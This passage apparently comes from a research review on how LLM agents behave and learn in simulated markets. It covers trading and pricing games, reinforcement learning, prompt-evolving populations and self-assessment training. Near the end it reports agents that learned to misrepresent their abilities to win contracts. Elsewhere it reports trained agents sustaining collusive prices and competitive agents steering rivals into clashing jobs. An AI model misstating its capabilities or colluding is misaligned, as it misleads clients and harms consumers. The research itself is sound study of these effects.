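Most of the agents described so far had rivals from the first round, so it is hard to tell what competition added to the abilities they had from earlier training. Tran and Yu come closest to separating the two effects. They tested the same models in a market with and without rivals, and separately trained some small models to see what changed.

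### One trader, then two, then three

In the trading game, an asset has a new value each period, which only the informed traders know. They place orders to buy or sell, while other traders place random orders. A market maker sees only the total of all orders and sets the price at λ times that total, so a trader that buys more also pays more per unit.

Suppose a lone informed trader knows that the asset is worth $1.46, and λ is 0.5. If we ignore the random orders, buying 0.73 units sets the price at about $0.37 and earns $0.80. Buying 1.46 units sets it at $0.73 and earns $1.07. Buying 2.92 units sets it at $1.46 and earns nothing. In general, the best order for an asset worth *v* is *v*/(2λ), which here is one unit per dollar of value. With *n* informed traders, each orders *v*/((*n* + 1)λ) in the Nash equilibrium, because the rivals' orders also move the price.

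In a deeper market, with more random trading, each order moves the price less. If random trading quadruples, λ falls to a quarter of its value and the best order quadruples. The standard prompt doesn't give λ, so agents have to infer it from past orders and prices. Tran and Yu used the elasticity of order size to measure how well lone traders did this. It is 1 if orders grow in proportion to depth and 0 if they don't change.

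Seven models without reasoning had elasticities of 0.03 to 0.34, while five with reasoning had elasticities of 0.92 to 1.00. Without reasoning, Qwen3-32B ordered 0.78 units per unit of value in a thin market, where 0.5 was best, and 0.83 in a deep one, where 2 was best. In the two models tested with and without reasoning, it raised elasticity from 0.11 to 0.92 (Qwen3-8B) and from 0.06 to 0.99 (GPT-5.4-nano). These models traded alone, so competition can't explain the improvement. Lack of information doesn't explain the low elasticities either, because stating the price rule in the prompt barely helped the two non-reasoning models that Tran and Yu tested with it.

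They then added rivals in the deep market. The table gives each trader's order per unit of value.

| | Alone | One rival | Two rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best order alone, or Nash order with rivals | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.15 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.14 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, with reasoning | 1.88 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 1.81 | 0.83 | 0.70 |

GPT-5.4-nano cut its order by about half whether it had one rival or two. A level-1 player, which expects its rivals to trade as if they were alone, would halve its order if it had one rival but stop trading if it had two. GPT-5.4-nano therefore seems to have followed a simple rule of ordering half as much if anyone else is informed, rather than working out what its rivals would do.

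Only GPT-5.5 played the Nash equilibrium at every number of rivals. It may have calculated the equilibrium, or reached it by repeatedly choosing the best reply to its estimate of the others' orders. Either way, it could do this without any training in this market, and nothing suggests that facing rivals gave it the ability.

The wording of the prompt can also have an effect that looks like competition. A lone Qwen3-8B trader, without reasoning, ordered 0.66 units per unit of value when told that nobody else knew the value, and 0.97 when told that others might. Adding a real rival under the second wording changed its order by only −0.07, within the margin of error. In theory, a rival should have lowered the order by 0.29. Comparing only "alone" with "one rival", and changing the prompt to match, would have made the effect of the wording look like an effect of competition.

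### What reinforcement learning taught

Tran and Yu ran most of their training experiments in the market from the earlier pricing example, where each unit costs $1, the Nash price is $1.47 and the fully collusive price is $1.93. Their main model was Qwen3-0.6B, which is tiny by current standards. Before training, it typically charged about $8.60 and ignored its rival.

The researchers trained separate copies of the model against three kinds of rival, rewarding each price for the profit it earned immediately and later. They then had each trained model compete against a copy of itself and forced one of the two firms to cut its price by 10%. The table describes the first run for each kind of rival.

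| Training rival | Usual price when paired with itself | Response to a 10% cut |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of itself | $1.50 | None |
| A rival that repeats the model's last price | $2.00 | None |
| A rival that often undercuts the collusive price | $2.00 | Matches the cut |

Training against copies of itself taught the model to add a fixed 50 cents to its cost, close to the best markup of 47 cents. When Tran and Yu multiplied all costs and values by ten, the model still added about 50 cents, although the best markup was now $4.73. The copies never undercut each other systematically, so training gave the model no reason to learn how to respond to undercutting.

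The models in the other two rows charged the same price and earned almost the same profit, but only one pair enforced that price. The model trained against a copying rival had learned that its own price cuts were unprofitable. When its partner cut prices, it did nothing, so the partner profited. The model trained against an undercutting rival matched the cut, which made cutting unprofitable. Tran and Yu count this response as punishment because it deters cheating, regardless of the rule that produces it.

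Even this punishment made a 10% price cut unprofitable in only four of nine training runs, and cuts of up to 5% were still profitable. Copying the rival's last price is also a very simple rule, so an agent can punish without much of a model of its rival.

Training produced something like planning when it rewarded later profits. Against the copying rival, the model learned to keep its price high when Tran and Yu credited each price with its effect on later periods, but learned to charge about the Nash price when they credited each price only with the current period's profit. The rival was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the training reward.

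But in nine runs, the models never learned the best response to the undercutting rival, a brief price war. The war costs money at first but stops the rival from undercutting for ten periods. In each run, the model tried it only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 chances, too rarely for training to reinforce it. When Tran and Yu replaced one response in ten with a price war, the model learned it in all four runs, but in three of them it used the war only in situations like those where they had forced it.

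Reinforcement learning therefore mostly strengthened behaviour that the model already tried. Larger models may try more, but untrained models with up to 32 billion parameters started the price war in at most 1.5% of their responses. A much simpler algorithm that tries every price learned the price war in 49 of 50 runs, using 30 times as much experience.

Untrained agents rarely punished price cuts either. Tran and Yu found that only GPT-5.2 did, out of nine models in the pricing market. Qwen3-32B also responded to some cuts more strongly than its immediate profit would justify, but it did the same when told to consider only the current period, so it wasn't acting to protect later profits. GPT-5.2 matched 10% cuts in full, but it kept prices near the collusive level in only two of eight sessions.

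In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), another example of training in a market, five language-model firms sold the same good for 365 simulated days. Untrained firms failed to avoid ruinous price competition. Agents trained with targeted reinforcement learning did better than leading untrained models. The untrained firms evidently learned less from competing than the trained agents learned from training.

### Changing the goal, or removing it

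*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli, 2026) changed the agents' goal instead of the number of rivals. Five small models ran for 30 rounds, using energy for every token they wrote and earning it by answering exam questions, which served as jobs. An agent that ran out of energy shut down unless another agent donated some. One prompt told agents to maximise their own energy, and the other told them to maximise the group's total.

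Agents with the competitive goal never donated. With the group goal, one small model used 29% of its actions to donate, and the two largest models, which used energy fastest, stayed active for longer. The three small models earned more energy than they spent under the competitive goal, but less under the group goal.

If two agents solved the same job, they split the reward, so it helped to predict what others would choose. Agents with the competitive goal chose the same job 12.8 times per run, compared with 8.6 for agents with the group goal. Part of the gap arose because agents with the group goal attempted about a tenth fewer jobs. Agents may also have caused some of these clashes deliberately. Before choosing, agents recommended jobs to each other, and those with the competitive goal more often sent several others to the same job while avoiding it themselves. This could make rivals split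 a reward, though Hansen and colleagues don't show that the agents intended it.

Both prompts place the agents among other agents, so the experiment tests the effect of telling them to compete, not the effect of having competitors. Changing one sentence in the prompt was enough to switch donations on or off, which suggests that the models could already both donate and withhold donations.

Changing the rules in AI-Work also altered how much agents invested in training. Chiu and colleagues found that agents bid lower and trained less when they could see the previous round's winning prices, and trained more over time when pay depended on the quality of their work. The models stayed the same, so the rule changes did not give them a new ability.

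*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) tested agents without rivals or an assigned goal. Six models ran three times each for ten cycles, with a memory and a prompt allowing them to do what they wanted. In seven runs, the agents started projects. In four, they designed experiments on their own thinking, and in the other seven they wrote philosophy about their own nature. All runs of GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all runs of Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy.

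One o3 agent spent its ten cycles on an algorithm inspired by ant colonies. It drew up a three-cycle timetable for testing the algorithm, wrote the code and found four bugs in it. Agents can therefore plan over several steps and write at length about themselves even when they are not competing. However, the prompt encouraged this by calling the agents autonomous and telling them that they existed in cycles and would read their own notes.

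An agent can write about itself without assessing itself accurately. One Gemini 2.5 Pro agent predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the human operator. It instead began by reading its notes, then described this as consistent with its nature. Szeider attributes the patterns to training data and model design, not to real self-awareness.

### The same agent, early and late

If competition develops an ability during a run, the agent should improve as the run goes on. Deshpande and Jacobson's agent improved against the rival that always played its Nash strategy. Over 100 periods, the agent tried different levels of output and investment, then gradually settled on the Nash values. Against another language-model agent, prices also rose gradually before levelling off at a high level.

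Agents can therefore learn during a run, and what they learn depends on the rival. But a rival that never changes is just part of the environment. An agent could find the best response by trial and error, as it could in a market with no rivals. Without a matching run in which the agent is alone, the experiment can't show whether competition helped it learn.

Hansen and colleagues offer a better test of memory by rerunning their simulation without any record of past rounds. Hard jobs then rose from 38% to 57% of attempts under the competitive goal, and from 36% to 58% under the group goal. Remembering past results seems to have made agents more cautious by about the same amount under both goals, so this effect didn't require a competitive goal.

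The benefit of this caution is less clear. Under the competitive goal, four of the five agents earned more energy per unit spent when they had no memory, though results varied a lot between runs. In the coding-contract experiment, feedback also had a larger effect on how much work some models accepted than on how well they chose jobs.

Seeing a rival's moves can make an agent play worse. When two Qwen3-8B traders in Tran and Yu's market could see each other's orders, their combined orders per unit of value grew by almost 0.3 every 100 periods, compared with about 0.07 when they saw only the total. They were already ordering more than the Nash amount, so this growth took them further from it.

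Agents also learn little if they rarely try anything new, as with the cautious agents in Yao and colleagues' long-run games. When the prompt didn't mention a time horizon, the agents switched erratically between short-term and long-term play. The training runs that never found the price war had a similar problem, since an agent can't learn much from experience or training about a strategy it doesn't try.

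### Training self-assessment directly

Models can also learn to judge their own abilities without a market. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained models to decide, before attempting a maths or science question, whether to solve it or pass it to a stronger system. They measured what each model could do by having it answer every question five times. They report that prompting alone did not bring out reliable self-assessment, which is consistent with the overconfidence of untrained models in the coding experiments.

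The researchers compared two ways of training. Supervised training teaches the model to reproduce either the right decision alone or an explanation followed by the right decision. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own reasoning and decision, then receives a reward of +1 if the decision is right and −1 if it is wrong.

Both methods change the weights the model uses to solve problems, so training can make its self-assessment out of date. Suppose a model can solve 80 of 100 questions and learns to recognise which ones. If the same training leaves it able to solve only 10, it will accept about 70 questions it can no longer solve. Yang and colleagues therefore retested each model's abilities after training.

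After supervised training on the decision alone, six models kept an average of 34% of their original problem-solving performance in maths and 20% in science. Adding explanations raised these averages to between 83% and 91%. With reinforcement learning, the models averaged about 101% of their original performance in maths and 102% in science.

Reinforcement learning also gave the best self-assessment in most cases, though not for every model in science. In maths, Qwen3-4B made the right decision about whether to solve a question itself 87.8% of the time after reinforcement learning, compared with 79.0% after supervised training on a stronger model's explanations. The supervised model chose to solve 82.4% of the questions and could solve 81.8%, so its overall confidence closely matched its ability. But it was poor at distinguishing the questions it could solve from those it couldn't, and would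 have made more correct decisions by always choosing to solve them.

These models had no rivals and no income to protect, so competition is not necessary for better self-assessment, at least on exam questions. Feedback on whether the model's judgement was right is a useful training signal, but an agent in a market doesn't get that feedback from a job it lost on price.

### Why selection is different from learning

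The average success rate in a market can also rise without any agent improving. Suppose four agents succeed on 20, 40, 60 and 80% of jobs. The two worst go bankrupt, and copies of the two best replace them. The average rises from 50 to 70%, but neither surviving agent has improved.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) studies competition without training among 20 agents that answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. They had no memory or feedback and didn't know how they were paid. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it. The same model wrote the new agent's prompt by rewriting the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents.

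In one market, each answer earned 100 units of currency and each mistake cost 500, so an agent needed at least 80% accuracy to break even. Average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In another market, mistakes were free but each token cost one unit. Average token use fell by almost half, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, although wrong answers earned no more than correct ones. Working through the arithmetic takes tokens, so selection for agents that used few tokens also removed accurate ones.

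The rewriting itself may have improved some prompts. In a control where agents were replaced at random, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. This rise was not statistically significant, but it means that selection may not explain all the improvement in the first market. Accuracy in the first market still ended significantly higher than in the control.

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) combined selection with auctions. Its agents also shared one model with fixed weights and had different prompts. At each step of a task, agents that considered themselves suited to that step bid for the right to act. The winner paid its bid to the previous winner and kept any reward from the task.

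Suppose an agent pays 3 to plan a solution. A second agent pays it 5 for the right to carry out the plan, and earns a reward of 10. The planner gains 2 and the second agent gains 5. An agent can therefore profit by making progress that others will pay to continue. Each agent also pays rent. Those that run out of money disappear, while the richest produce modified copies.

The agents bid against each other but did not learn how much to bid. Each received a fixed bid on entry, slightly above its competitors' bids, so that it would get at least one chance to act. An agent that bid more than its work was worth lost money and eventually disappeared. The surviving bids could therefore look well judged even though no agent had estimated its own value.

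On a set of maths problems, a population using Llama 3.1 8B improved from 15.9% to 57.0% in its best run. A single agent without the population's restrictions scored 51.9%. But the population averaged 43.9% across runs, so it did not reliably beat the single agent.

In a test on financial research, the full system averaged 52.5%. Removing the auctions lowered this to 48.0%, removing the copies of successful agents lowered it to 33.5%, and removing the new agents that replaced failed ones lowered it to 26.0%. Competition for each turn therefore contributed less than changes to the population of agents. The model guided these changes by rewriting failed agents' prompts to correct their mistakes. Qi and colleagues note that changing only prompts may not be enough for tasks that require new skills.

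An experimenter can tell learning, selection and weight training apart by finding out what makes the improvement disappear.

| | Learning within a run | Selection among agents | Weight training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | An agent's history or notes | Which prompts remain in the market | The model's weights |
| What undoes it | Wiping the agent's memory | Restoring the original mix of prompts | Restoring the original weights |
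| Example | An agent settles on the Nash quantity | Arithmetic agents become more accurate | A model learns which questions to pass on |

Some systems combine competition with training. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), pairs of agents with private records of their abilities bid for contracts and revised their own instructions as they went. According to Pilgrim and colleagues, the agents came to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts. These agents changed in response to competition, whereas the arithmetic agents had no information that they were competing.

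In real markets, selection may happen even if agents never learn, because businesses copy agents that make money and shut down those that don't. This selection could favour accurate self-assessment where failed jobs are expensive, but it could also favour agents that overstate their abilities where clients can't easily check their claims.
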